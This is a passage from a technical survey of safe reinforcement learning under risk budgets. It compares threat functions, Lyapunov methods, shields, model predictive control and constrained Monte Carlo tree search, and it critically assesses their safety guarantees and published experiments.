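The proof assumes that the threats are exact and that the baseline's threat from the start is at most $x$. Without discounting, the baseline must therefore be $T$ times safer than the budget requires. For 200-step laps with a budget of 0.01, the baseline can crash at most once in 20,000 laps on average.

A baseline whose expected cost from the start, $b$, is within the budget but above $x$ can still be useful if the agent lowers the threshold to $x = (c-b)/(T-1)$. Fewer actions then pass, but the policy stays within the budget because the least threatening first action has a threat of at most $b$ and each of the remaining $T-1$ steps adds at most the new $x$. In a ten-step task with $c = 0.01$ and $b = 0.004$, the new threshold is about 0.00067.

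The threats are estimated by simulation, so they contain errors. If every estimate is within $e$ of the true value, the agent can apply the threshold $x - e$ to the estimates. Any action that passes then has a true threat of at most $x$, and the proof still holds. With $x = 0.001$ and $e = 0.0004$, only actions with an estimated threat of 0.0006 or less are secure. The starting state must also have an action that passes this stricter test.

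Errors also affect states with no secure action. The action with the lowest estimated danger may be up to $2e$ more dangerous than the safest one. The agent can avoid this problem by following the baseline in these states, which adds no danger relative to the baseline, however poor the estimates are. Maeda and colleagues allow this in the more general version of their rule, which accepts any choice in such a state that is no more dangerous on average than the baseline's.

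The same precaution is sensible when the estimated danger is an upper bound, such as the sum of the dangers from separate obstacles. An action whose upper bound is below $x$ is certainly safe, but the action with the lowest upper bound is not always the least dangerous.

This correction is possible only if $e$ is smaller than $x$. In the 200-step example, the error must be below 0.00005 for every action the agent might choose. An average error of that size is not enough, because a reward-seeking agent will tend to find higher-reward actions whose danger the network has underestimated.

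*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses nearly the same rule and shows how the guarantee weakens with less knowledge. The agent may take an action if the probability of an accident, with the backup policy taking over afterwards, is below a limit for that step. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The suggested limit is $c/T$ for an episode of $T$ steps. The guarantee holds from the beginning of training if the transition probabilities are known. It becomes statistical if the model is estimated from data. If the agent learns the danger without a model, the only guarantee is eventual convergence.

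### Sharing out the budget more closely

The limits can differ between steps. Goodall and Belardinelli require only that they add up to no more than the budget, and the theorem of Maeda and colleagues also allows a separate threshold $x_t$ for each step. In the two-lane task with the old slow lane, a designer could set the limit to 0.001 for the first step, zero for the next five, and 0.0023, 0.0022, 0.0021 and 0.002 for the last four, for a total of 0.0096. The fast lane's threat falls as fewer slow steps remain after it, and it is just within the limit at each of the last four steps.

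For this to work, the agent only needs to check an action against the threshold for the current step. The definition of secure actions requires the threat to be below the threshold at *every* step of the episode, which is stricter even with equal thresholds, but the proof never uses the other steps. If the agent checked only the current step, the overtaking manoeuvre with a risk of 0.0009 would be secure on the last two steps, even with the old slow lane.

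Unequal thresholds also make a guarantee possible for tasks with no fixed end, if they have a finite sum, as $c/2, c/4, c/8, \dots$ do. With these thresholds, an agent has less than a thousandth of its budget left after ten steps, so it can soon take only almost riskless actions.

The proof leaves some of the budget unused when it replaces the baseline's average threat with zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) avoids this by testing the difference between the threat of an action and the average threat of the backup policy in the same state. Without discounting, the recursion above shows that a policy's total cost equals the baseline's cost $b$ plus the sum of these differences, $g_t$, over all steps. If each difference is at most $(c-b)/T$, the total cost is at most $c$.

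With the old slow lane, $b$ is 0.001 and each action may add 0.0009 to the baseline's danger. The overtaking manoeuvre adds only 0.0008, so the robot may use it at every step without any improvement to the slow lane. The fast lane adds 0.0019 and remains forbidden. Every state has at least one permitted action under this rule, since the baseline's safest choice is never more dangerous than its average. The backup policy needs to be safe only from the starting state.

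Wagener and colleagues also bound the reward lost to the restriction. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, their final policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most $2P/(1-\gamma)$ plus the error of the learning algorithm, where $P$ is the probability that the comparison policy would ever propose a forbidden action. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $P = 0.01$, the first term is 2, out of a possible total reward of 100. If the best policy would nearly always propose a forbidden action at some point, the bound is too large to be useful. Maeda and colleagues give no such bound for the RP algorithm and say that it may miss the best safe policy.

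### Lyapunov functions

Engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system is stable by following a quantity, often energy, that the system steadily loses. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018), the quantity is the danger that the agent may still incur. Each state has an allowance $L(s)$, and the allowance in the starting state is at most $c$. A policy qualifies if, in every state,

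$$E_\pi\left[d(s,a) + L(s')\right] \le L(s).$$

The expected sum of the next action's cost and the allowance left at the next state $s'$ must not exceed the current allowance. Applying this condition at each state in turn until the episode ends shows that the episode's expected total cost is at most $L(s_0) \le c$.

To construct $L$, Chow and colleagues start from a baseline within the budget. They take its expected future cost and add an extra allowance $\epsilon$ for each step. In the simplest version $\epsilon$ is the same everywhere:

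$$\epsilon = \frac{c - b}{\text{expected length of the episode}}.$$

In the two-lane task this again comes to 0.0009. But the condition limits the *average* over the policy's random choices, while the RP algorithm tests each action separately. A robot that takes the fast lane with probability 0.47 and the slow lane otherwise has an expected cost of just under 0.001 per step, so its policy satisfies the condition and uses almost the whole budget of 0.01.

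This freedom requires more computation. After each round, the Lyapunov method makes its latest policy the new baseline, recalculates that policy's expected cost and puts any unused budget back into $\epsilon$. It must then solve a small linear program, an optimisation problem with linear conditions, for every state. The exact version also needs the transition probabilities, whereas reconnaissance needs only samples from a simulator.

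Chow and colleagues prove that their set of policies can contain the best policy if the baseline is close enough to it. They admit that this condition is hard to check, because doing so requires knowing how far the baseline is from a policy nobody has found yet.

They tested the method on a grid of 625 squares, where a vehicle had to reach a destination and could drive over obstacles at a cost of 1 each time. The budget was 5, and random errors diverted 5 per cent of moves. When the transition probabilities were known, their policy iteration method stayed within the budget and earned good rewards at all densities of obstacles. Competing methods that replace the cumulative limit with a stricter limit on each step were also safe, but hardly improved on the initial policy. The RP algorithm also turns a limit on the whole episode into a test of single actions, so it may have the same weakness,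 although its test is different.

For larger problems, Chow and colleagues estimate the costs and the episode length with neural networks, and the guarantee then depends on the errors being small. Maeda and colleagues object that an approximate allowance may admit unsafe policies, which is true, but so may an approximate threat function. Reconnaissance has the advantage of a fixed baseline, which leaves only one function to estimate and check. A 2019 follow-up, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extends the Lyapunov approach to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel.

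### Permissive strategies from a formal model

A designer who knows every transition probability can work out directly which actions are safe together. Junges and colleagues compute a *permissive strategy*, a list of allowed actions for each state such that every policy that keeps to the list is safe. An SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, chooses the allowed actions and a number $p(s)$ for each state. The conditions are

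$$p(s_0) \le c, \qquad p(s) = 1 \text{ in bad states}, \qquad p(s) \ge \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,p(s') \text{ for every allowed } a,$$

and every state must have at least one allowed action. The last inequality makes $p(s)$ at least as large as the accident probability under the *worst* allowed choices from that state onwards. Threat assumes that the baseline chooses the later actions, which is why the RP algorithm must divide its budget by $T$. A permissive strategy already takes the agent's later choices into account, so no division is necessary.

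If each step of the two-lane task counts as a separate state, a permissive strategy can allow both lanes on the first four steps and only the slow lane afterwards. The solver must choose these four steps in advance. To allow the fast lane on any four steps, it would have to rule out all 252 combinations of five. Junges and colleagues prove that the number of conflicting combinations can grow exponentially with the number of states, which makes a complete description of all safe policies impractical.

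Learning therefore proceeds in rounds. The solver finds one permissive strategy, the agent learns the best policy within it, and the solver then looks for another strategy that excludes the policies already tried. The solver doesn't need the performance costs as input, such as the fuel each surface takes, because the robot discovers them by driving. With enough rounds, this process will find the best safe policy.

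Their test problems had between 455 and 1,495 states. In one, a robot crossed a grid while avoiding a janitor who moved at random, and the first permissive strategy contained a policy with the optimal cost of 88.6. In the largest, an explorer had to cross a grid without losing contact with its controller for too long. The first round produced a policy with a cost of 163.1, and the seventh reduced it to 78.2. The optimum was 72.9. Jam, the room of moving obstacles, would have about $10^{36}$ states even on a coarse grid, which is far too many for this method.

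Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, use a simpler calculation that scales to larger problems. For each action, they calculate the probability of success if the agent takes that action and then follows the safest policy. The agent may choose only actions whose probability exceeds a threshold, which was 0.9999 in their experiments. If no action qualifies, the agent follows the safest policy. This calculation also needs transition probabilities, which they obtained by dividing positions into steps of 2 metres and vehicle speeds into steps of 2 metres per second. A left turn at a junction with another car and a pedestrian would have required about 23 million states, so they solved for the car and the pedestrian separately and allowed only actions that passed both tests.

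They state that the trained policy inherits the guarantee of 0.9999, but this does not follow from their rule, which does not divide the permitted risk among the steps. Suppose the safest policy carries no risk and another action has a 0.00009 chance of causing a collision. The rule allows this action. An agent that takes it at each of 28 steps, about the average length of their crossings, has a collision probability of 0.0025, about 25 times the permitted 0.0001. Testing the car and the pedestrian separately weakens the guarantee further, since an action could come close to the limit for both at once.

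Their agent had no collisions in 10,000 simulated crossings with both the car and the pedestrian, while an agent trained with collision penalties collided in 0.96 per cent. The safe agent was slower, taking 28 steps rather than 22. Even an agent that chose at random among the allowed actions never collided, which suggests that few of those actions came close to the limit. But 10,000 crossings are too few to confirm a collision probability of 0.0001, because even at three times that probability there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no collisions.

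Other researchers make the remaining budget part of the state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a shield, a system that blocks unsafe actions, and adds a safety level to each state to obtain a formal guarantee for the resulting policy. It notes that an earlier shield for probabilistic environments had no such guarantee. *ProSh* (2025) pairs each state with the expected cost that the agent may still incur. Its shield keeps this budget approximately constant on average from one step to the next, after counting the cost of the step itself, and ensures that some policy can still stay within it.

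With such a budget, the delivery robot could use the fast lane on *any* four steps and choose them along the way. After the fourth, too little budget would remain for a fifth, so the shield would keep the robot in the slow lane. However, the robot has to learn what to do for each combination of position and remaining budget, which makes the learning problem larger.

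## Learning to earn reward inside the safe set

The RP algorithm does not track the budget, so its planning problem is no larger than the original task. The P-MDP has the same states, rewards and transition probabilities as the task, but it allows only secure actions, or the least threatening action where none is secure. These limits already enforce the constraint, so it no longer appears in the problem. Maeda and colleagues therefore allow any standard reinforcement-learning method for learning to earn reward.

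They used a deep Q-network (DQN). When action $a$ in state $s$ earns $r$ and leads to $s'$, the network moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_x(s')} Q(s',a').$$

Here the maximum covers only the secure actions, whereas in an unrestricted task it covers every action. Suppose a delivery robot is at the entrance to a dangerous shortcut worth 100 points, and the best secure action there is worth 60. If the maximum included the shortcut, the robot would value the entrance at 100 and keep going there for points it isn't allowed to collect.

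### Detours through states without secure actions

In a state without secure actions, such as a skid towards a wall, this maximum doesn't exist. The agent has nothing to decide there either, since the rules fix its action. Maeda and colleagues found it cumbersome to calculate values for such states. They removed them from the P-MDP and folded their effects into the transitions between the remaining states:

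$$P'(s_2|s_1,a) = P(s_2|s_1,a) + P(\text{detour from } s_1 \text{ to } s_2 \text{ after } a).$$

A detour is a run of one or more states without secure actions, and $s_2$ is the first state afterwards that has one.

For example, a car takes a secure action on a wet bend. It goes straight to state A with probability 0.9 and skids with probability 0.1. If it skids, the least threatening actions bring it out of the skid in state A with probability 0.8 and in state B with probability 0.2. The folded probabilities are $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$ for A and $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$ for B. If some skids last until the episode ends, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the agent makes no further decisions. Instead of calculating these probabilities, a program can let the forced actions run and record the first state with a secure action as the result of the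 original choice.

Maeda and colleagues call the folded problem equivalent to the original for the policies in the safe set. Their definition, however, gives each folded step only the reward of the action that began it. Taken literally, this omits any points that the car gains or loses during the skid, and it discounts a long skid as if it were a single step. An exact version would move the estimate towards

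$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k \max_{a' \in A_x(s')} Q(s',a')$$

when the action and the detour together take $k$ steps. If the action earns 6 points and two skidding steps then cost 1 point each, the rewards come to about 4.03 at $\gamma = 0.99$, while the literal definition counts 6. The error would not make forbidden actions available, since the threat function alone decides that. It could make the agent too fond of secure actions that often lead to skids.

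### Why exploration is safe too

A DQN normally explores by taking a random action in a small share of steps, say one in ten. An unrestricted car would choose among all 15 combinations of steering and acceleration, including those that send it into the wall. In the P-MDP, the car chooses only among the secure ones. If six of the 15 are secure, each has a probability of about 0.017 per step of being chosen for exploration, and the other nine have none.

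The bound on total danger holds no matter how the agent chooses among the secure actions. An untrained network therefore stays within the budget, as does a half-trained one that picks a random secure action every tenth step. The network can even change mid-episode, because the proof adds up the extra danger step by step and applies the same limit to each step, whichever secure action the agent takes.

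Reconnaissance needs a simulator because it has to try dangerous actions, but Maeda and colleagues note that the P-MDP can be solved with or without one. If the threat function is accurate for the real environment and the baseline is safe enough, the agent could learn to earn reward there without violating the constraint, staying within its budget from the first episode. Accidents would still happen at up to the budgeted rate. In the 2019 experiments, both halves of the RP algorithm ran in simulation.

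The agent can't correct errors in the safe set by exploring inside it. If the threat network wrongly forbids a harmless manoeuvre, the agent will never try it and never discover the mistake. If the network wrongly allows a dangerous one, the agent may crash, but the crash won't change the threat function, which is already fixed.

The filter must also stay in place after training. The DQN is not trained on forbidden actions, so its value estimates for them are unreliable, and some will be too high. Without the filter, the agent could act on those estimates. By contrast, the final policy from SAILR, the intervention algorithm of Wagener and colleagues, can run safely without the intervention mechanism. For the RP agent, a fault in the threat network remains a hazard for as long as the agent operates.

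### One threat function for many rewards

If the reward changes, the designers only need to redo the planning, because neither the threat function nor the proof of the bound uses the reward. The budget $c$ affects only the threshold $x$, so if a regulator halves $c$, the designers halve $x$, check that the baseline still meets the new threshold, and redo the planning. A new kind of hazard needs its own reconnaissance, but the designers can add its threat to the existing ones, as they do with separate obstacles.

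Reusing a learned threat function with a new reward carries a risk that is absent when the threat function is exact. A car rewarded for distance mostly stays away from the walls, in positions where the threat is low and easy to estimate. If the same car were rewarded for passing close to the wall, it would repeatedly reach positions where a small error in the estimate determines whether an action is judged safe. Avoiding violations under the first reward would therefore be weak evidence of safety under the second. The 2019 experiments varied the task layouts but not the rewards, so only the theory supports reuse across rewards.

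### The 2019 experiments

Maeda and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated two-dimensional tasks. Circuit is the 200-step drive around a track. In Jam, the agent has 100 steps to leave a square room three units across. The agent and the eight obstacles are discs of radius 0.1. The agent can move up to 0.1 units per step, and the obstacles up to 0.06. The agent earns around 85 points for its progress if it reaches the exit, and loses 50 points for each collision. In Point Gather, the agent collects two apples, worth 10 points each, in a field with ten bombs.

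The RP agent was compared with model predictive control (MPC), which looks a few steps ahead before each move, and a public implementation of constrained policy optimization (CPO). It was also compared with DQNs whose actions were unrestricted, trained with several penalty weights for danger. In Jam, the weight started at 5 and moved gradually to its final value during training. The unrestricted DQNs had the same network as the RP agent, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the threat function.

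The learning curves, averaged over ten random seeds, are the most direct evidence about safety during learning. On Circuit and Jam, the RP agent had the lowest crash rate throughout training, though not necessarily zero, and the highest reward at almost every stage. A working restriction should produce this result because it protects the agent even before it has learned anything.

The table shows the average reward of the trained policies, with the probability of a crash in brackets. MPC planned four steps ahead in Circuit and three in Jam. The table labels the light and heavy penalties by their weights, which are 0 and 200 in Circuit and 5 and 500 in Jam.

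| Task | RP | MPC | DQN, light penalty | DQN, heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit, training track | 1439 (0) | 1055 (0.35) | 1432 (0.05) | 933 (0.4) |
| Circuit, narrowed track | 377 (0) | 959 (0.55) | −151 (1.0) | −145 (0.99) |
| Circuit, circular track | 130 (0) | 351 (0) | −189 (1.0) | −171 (1.0) |
| Jam, 3 obstacles | 78.2 (0) | 77.5 (0.05) | 77.2 (0.04) | 4.4 (0.17) |
| Jam, 8 obstacles (training) | 69.1 (0) | 65.3 (0.2) | 47.1 (0.38) | −1.0 (0.24) |
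| Jam, 15 obstacles | 33.0 (0.02) | 36.6 (0.45) | 16.5 (0.66) | −16.8 (0.51) |
| Seconds per Circuit episode | 1.0 | 36.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Seconds per Jam episode | 1.2 | 285 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On the training track, the RP agent lost almost no reward by being cautious. It earned 1439 points, and the DQN without an extra penalty earned 1432. The DQN crashed in 5 per cent of episodes, which at 200 points per collision lowered its score by about 10 points, so the two cars drove roughly the same distance.

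In Jam, the RP agent makes less progress towards the exit than MPC, but the collision penalty obscures this in the scores. With eight obstacles, MPC crashed in a fifth of its episodes and so lost at least 10 points on average. Without those losses it would have scored at least 75, compared with 69.1 for the RP agent. With 15 obstacles, removing the collision penalties gives about 59 for MPC and 34 for the RP agent. If each crash involved a single collision, the RP agent would score higher with 15 obstacles only if the penalty were more than about 58 points per collision. A penalty that high is justified if a collision means an injured pedestrian, but an operator who fears only a scratched bumper might reasonably choose MPC.

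MPC was far slower than the RP agent, taking almost three seconds per move in Jam against 12 milliseconds. Looking only two steps ahead cut MPC's time for an episode to 2.8 seconds, but the crash rate rose to 0.59. These times exclude training, which MPC doesn't need. The RP algorithm first simulated five billion steps of reconnaissance and then trained its DQN, with a learning rate that fell over three million iterations. This preparation makes sense for a robot that will make many journeys or has to react quickly.

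### Unfamiliar layouts

Maeda and colleagues also tested the trained policies on track layouts not used in training. The RP agent did not crash on the narrowed track or the circular one, while the DQNs crashed in almost every episode. Much of this difference arose because the threat function received the positions of the new walls, whereas the DQN on its own had learned one track and, as Maeda and colleagues point out, had no information that the walls had moved.

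Jam gives a fairer comparison because its obstacles also move during training, so any successful agent has to respond to them. When the number of obstacles rose from eight to 15, the RP agent crashed with probability 0.02 and the lightly penalised DQN with probability 0.66. The RP agent could adapt because its threat networks had learned about one object at a time. Their estimates can be summed for any number of obstacles, though the sum becomes more conservative as that number grows.

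The RP agent earned little reward on the new tracks. On the narrowed track, it earned 377 points, less than a third of the reward for a full lap. MPC earned 959 but crashed in more than half of its episodes. On the circular track, neither crashed, and MPC earned 351 points to the RP agent's 130, so the RP agent's extra caution did not measurably improve safety there.

The low reward may be due to overestimated danger, since adding up the threats of separate wall points can leave very few secure actions on a narrow track. The DQN may also have chosen badly among the allowed actions because it had learned its action values on a different track. Retraining it on the new track with the same threat function would show which mattered more. If the reward stayed low, the threat function would be responsible.

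The trade-off was similar in Point Gather, where the penalised DQN earned more than the RP agent but had a crash rate of about 0.8. With ten bombs around two apples, an apple will often lie close to a bomb, and a threat function based on a crude baseline probably rules out some approaches that a careful agent could make safely.

### Testing the claim of no compromise

Maeda and colleagues describe their method in the 2019 paper's abstract as working "without making any compromise on the safety constraints". Their theorem supports this when the threat function is exact and the baseline meets the threshold, but neither condition held in the experiments.

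The paper describes the baseline as "not necessarily safe". A car that turns at random in two steps out of five, regardless of where the walls are, will crash far more often than the once in 20,000 laps that the theorem allows at a budget of 0.01.

The threat functions did not measure full episodes either, because the rollouts behind them lasted five steps. A weaker guarantee survives this change. If an action has at most a probability $x$ of leading to a crash within five steps, it has at most that probability of causing one immediately. Over an episode of $T$ steps, therefore,

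$$P(\text{accident}) \le Tx + P(\text{the agent enters a state with no secure action}).$$

With $x = c/T$, the first term alone uses the whole budget. The second term has no theoretical limit, because five-step rollouts miss more distant dead ends. Maeda and colleagues could have measured it by counting how often the agent detoured, which would have been more informative than the crash rate alone.

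The crude baseline also makes the real danger smaller than the inequality suggests. An action passes only if the car would probably survive four more steps of random driving afterwards. The trained agent drives much better than that, so most secure actions are likely to be far safer than their estimated threat implies. This may explain why the agent crashed so rarely even though it did not meet the conditions of the theorem. The good results therefore depended on a margin whose size nobody had calculated, which is weaker than a guarantee.

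The estimates were too coarse for a strict threshold in any case. For Jam, a budget of 0.01 gives an undiscounted threshold of 0.0001. With about 667 rollouts per action from each starting state, a single crash would give an estimate of 0.0015, 15 times the threshold. Finer estimates depend on how well the network combines similar states.

The paper also doesn't give the budget or the threshold behind the results, so it is unclear what would have counted as a violation. A crash probability of 0.02 in the room with 15 obstacles is within a budget of 0.05 but twice a budget of 0.01. The experiments can therefore show that the RP agent crashed less than the others, but not that it kept to its constraint.

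The crash rates of zero have a similar weakness, because the paper does not give the number of test episodes. The heavily penalised DQN's crash rate of 0.99 on the narrowed track suggests there were at least 67, the fewest that can produce a rate that rounds to 0.99. Even with 100 episodes, an agent with a true crash probability of 0.03 would have about a 5 per cent chance of finishing all of them without a crash.

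The RP agent had protection beyond the threat function, because it also learned from the rewards in Circuit and Jam, which already include a penalty for collisions. On the training track, that penalty alone reduced the DQN's crash rate to 0.05. Testing an agent that chose at random among the secure actions, as Bouton and colleagues did in their driving experiments, would have shown how much the threat function achieves by itself.

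All three tasks were simple. The agents moved on a flat field, the test simulator used the same physics as the reconnaissance simulator, and the obstacles in Jam moved at random without reacting to the agent. These conditions suit the method, so the results show that it can work but not how well it would perform in real traffic.

### The 2021 version and related algorithms

The 2021 conference version oversamples dangerous events, which should make the estimates less coarse but does not make a poor baseline safer. Maeda and colleagues report that the method did better than classical approaches in several tasks, including navigation among moving obstacles. In the abstract, they replace the words about making no compromise with a claim that the algorithm has "several useful theoretical properties."

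Other groups have supported the general design with their own algorithms rather than by repeating the RP experiments. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) also uses a learned estimate of danger while the agent explores. In navigation, manipulation and locomotion tasks, this led to significantly fewer catastrophic failures during training than earlier methods, with competitive task performance. Some failures still occurred, as expected when the estimate is learned rather than exact.

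*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, 2020) uses one policy to pursue the task and another to take over in zones where the agent has learned to expect trouble. The RP agent makes a similar switch when it runs out of secure actions. SAILR, which Wagener and colleagues designed for limits on accident probability, also separates safety from reward. In their experiments, it violated constraints far less during training than standard methods for safe or constrained reinforcement learning. Like the DQN inside the P-MDP, the learning algorithm inside SAILR is an ordinary one designed for tasks without constraints.

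## Simulating ahead at every decision

An agent with a fast enough simulator can simulate its actions just before it acts, so it does not have to know in advance how dangerous they are. The simulations cover only the agent's present situation, including any obstacle that has just appeared.

### Model predictive control

In model predictive control (MPC), the planner searches at each step $t$ for the sequence of $H$ actions that solves

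$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} E\left[\sum_{k=1}^{H}\gamma^{k} r_{t+k}\right] \quad \text{subject to no predicted accident in the next } H \text{ steps}.$$

The agent carries out only the first action. It then observes its actual state and solves the problem again from there, so small prediction errors do not build up from one decision to the next. The planning horizon $H$ is usually much shorter than the episode.

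If the environment is deterministic and the horizon short, a linear approximation is often good enough, and a computer can evaluate it almost instantly. Otherwise the planner has to try sequences of actions, and their number grows quickly with the horizon. The driving circuit has 15 actions, so there are 3,375 three-step sequences and 50,625 four-step sequences. The four-step search of Maeda and colleagues took 0.18 seconds per decision. If each further step multiplies the work by 15, a six-step search would take about 41 seconds. In Jam, where the obstacles also move at random, going from two steps to three multiplied the computing time by about 100.

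### Accidents beyond the horizon

A search can reject an action only if the accident happens within the horizon. The car on the circuit needs five steps to brake from top speed, so a four-step search ends while the car is still moving and cannot show that it will stop in time.

Suppose the car is heading straight for a wall 0.39 units away at its top speed of 0.1, and in each step it first moves and then changes speed by at most 0.02. If it brakes at once, it travels $0.1 + 0.08 + 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.30$ units and stops short of the wall. If it holds its speed for one more step and then brakes, it needs 0.40 units to stop and crashes. But a four-step search simulates only the first $0.1 + 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.34$ units of this path, so it finds no collision and lets the car hold its speed. At the next decision, 0.29 units remain and braking covers 0.28 units in four steps, so the search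 still finds no collision. It detects the crash one step later, when braking can no longer prevent it.

This calculation assumes that the car drives in a straight line. The car in Maeda and colleagues' experiments can also turn by up to 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) per step, which would let it avoid some walls, and they do not give this calculation as the reason for MPC's crashes.

A planner can keep the short horizon and still avoid the problem by accepting only sequences that end with the car stopped. Once it finds one, the car can always complete it and stay where it stops. With four steps, this rule limits the speed to 0.06, because the action being checked takes one step and leaves only three for braking. The rule also works only for obstacles that don't move, and in Jam an obstacle can run into a stationary agent.

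### Tree search with a cost budget

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) looks further ahead by spending most of its simulations on promising sequences. It builds a tree whose root is the present state and whose branches are actions and their possible results. Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, describe how CC-MCP, an algorithm that Lee and colleagues published in 2018, adapts this search to a cost budget. The planner repeats four stages until its time runs out:

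1. Selection: the planner moves down the tree from the root. In each state it takes the action with the highest value of

$$\hat Q_R(s,a) - \lambda \hat Q_C(s,a) + K\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $\hat Q_R$ and $\hat Q_C$ are the average reward and cost that have followed the action so far, $\lambda$ is the weight on cost, $K$ is a constant, and $N$ counts visits. The last term favours actions that the planner has seldom tried.

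2. Expansion: at the edge of the tree, the planner adds a new state.
3. Simulation: a simple default policy continues from the new state, and the planner records the reward and cost.
4. Backup: the planner adds these results to the averages of every action on the path back to the root.

After each round, CC-MCP also adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\hat V_C - c)\right),$$

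where $\hat V_C$ is the estimated cost from the root and $\alpha$ is a step size. This is the Lagrangian method again, but here the violations that push the weight up happen in simulation. The difficulty is that the weight has to settle before the agent must act. If it is still too low, the agent takes too much risk, and if it is too high, the agent gives up reward for nothing.

Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, avoid the single weight. For each state in the tree, their planner, T-UCT, estimates a curve of the best reward available at each level of expected cost. It then finds the points on the curve just below and just above the budget and chooses between their actions at random. Suppose a robot has a budget of 0.01 and two routes, one with a reward of 6 and an expected cost of 0.002, the other with a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 0.018. The robot should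 take the riskier route with probability

$$\frac{0.01 - 0.002}{0.018 - 0.002} = 0.5,$$

which uses the whole budget and earns 8 on average.

The planner must also update the remaining budget after each real action. Subtracting only the cost that the agent actually incurred can let it exceed the budget in expectation. Kurečka and colleagues point out that a gamble with an even chance of costing 1 adds 0.5 to the expected cost whether or not the agent loses. Suppose the budget is 0.5. An agent that wins the gamble and subtracts nothing can gamble again, and if it continues until it loses, its expected cost approaches 1, twice the budget. T-UCT sets the remaining budget to zero after either result, because the plan had already used the whole 0.5 on the gamble. Kurečka and colleagues found faulty budget updates in both CC-MCP and another planner, RAMCP. In RAMCP, the budget could grow until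 the planner effectively ignored the constraint.

T-UCT's guarantee is asymptotic. If some policy meets the budget, then for any margin $\epsilon > 0$, enough simulations per decision will keep the expected cost below $c + \epsilon$, but the theorem does not specify how many are needed. In one test, an agent drove through a model of Manhattan with 250 junctions, earning a reward of 1 for each maintenance request it completed and incurring a cost of 0.1 for each accepted request it failed to reach in time. With about 390 simulations per decision, T-UCT's average cost was within the budget in roughly 74 per cent of the configurations. All the configurations passed a more lenient statistical test that allowed the cost to exceed the budget by 0.05. That is one extra late job in every two runs, but if the budget were a 0.01 probability of crashing, the same excess would allow a probability of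 0.06, six times the intended risk. CC-MCP met the Manhattan budget more often, mainly because it refused almost every request.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) identifies a further difficulty that helps explain why replanning under an average budget often works badly. Suppose a road is icy on one trip in ten. A plan that accepts a crash risk of 0.1 on ice and none otherwise has an average risk of 0.01 and may be the best plan within a budget of 0.01. When the car reaches the ice, it can keep to the plan and accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing, or apply the original budget from that point and abandon the plan. The paper adds limits on cost that depend on what has happened so far, and these can rule out such plans from the start.

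Several recent planners address the worst outcomes directly. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent. If the simulated estimate meets the limit and every internal state of the tree has been visited enough times, then with high probability the true value exceeds the limit by at most a small margin. This may be hard to achieve in practice, because 20 visits to a state give only one outcome in the worst 5 per cent. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) builds aversion to bad outcomes into the objective instead of setting a separate limit. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) compares planners partly by the number of catastrophic events in test rollouts, which an average return can hide.

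### A learned danger estimate inside the search

C-MCTS, an algorithm by Parthasarathy and colleagues, estimates cost outside the search tree. It assumes two simulators. One is accurate but too slow to use between decisions, so it is used only for training. The agent plans with the other, which is fast but crude, during operation.

They train a safety critic, a set of neural networks that predict the future cost of an action, in the accurate simulator. They collect the training data by running MCTS with different weights on cost, so the data include reckless and cautious behaviour as well as behaviour near the limit. They then test the planner with the new critic and repeat the process until the planner meets the budget in that simulator.

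During operation, the critic acts at the expansion stage. The planner prunes an action at depth $t$ of the tree if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \beta^k d(s_k,a_k) + \beta^t \hat Q_C(s_t,a_t) > c,$$

where the sum is the cost already incurred along the simulated path and $\hat Q_C$ is the critic's estimate of the cost to come. The planner no longer has to find a weight, and it wastes no simulations below a pruned branch.

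The test depends on the critic predicting the costs of the policy the agent will follow. If its predictions are based on more cautious behaviour later on, small risks can add up, because a risk that causes no accident adds nothing to the cost incurred. The same happens in the RP algorithm when the threshold equals the budget.

The main test task was Rocksample, in which a rover crosses a grid and collects good rocks while avoiding bad ones. A sensor helps the rover tell them apart but becomes less reliable with distance. Each measurement has a cost of 1, and the total discounted cost may not exceed 1, so a violation means too many measurements rather than an accident. With $\beta = 0.95$, a single measurement on the first step reaches this limit, while a rover that waits 14 steps can take two in a row, at a discounted cost of $0.95^{14} + 0.95^{15} \approx 0.95$.

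On a grid of 7 by 7 squares with eight rocks, C-MCTS earned 11.0 with 1,024 simulations per decision, and CC-MCP earned 9.83 with about a million. C-MCTS also had the fewest cost violations over 100 episodes, although its average cost was closest to the limit. An ordinary MCTS with a well-chosen fixed weight kept its average cost near the limit but had many violations. The simulation counts do not measure the difference in speed, because C-MCTS also has to run its neural networks at each expansion. Parthasarathy and colleagues did not compare running times because the two programs were in different languages.

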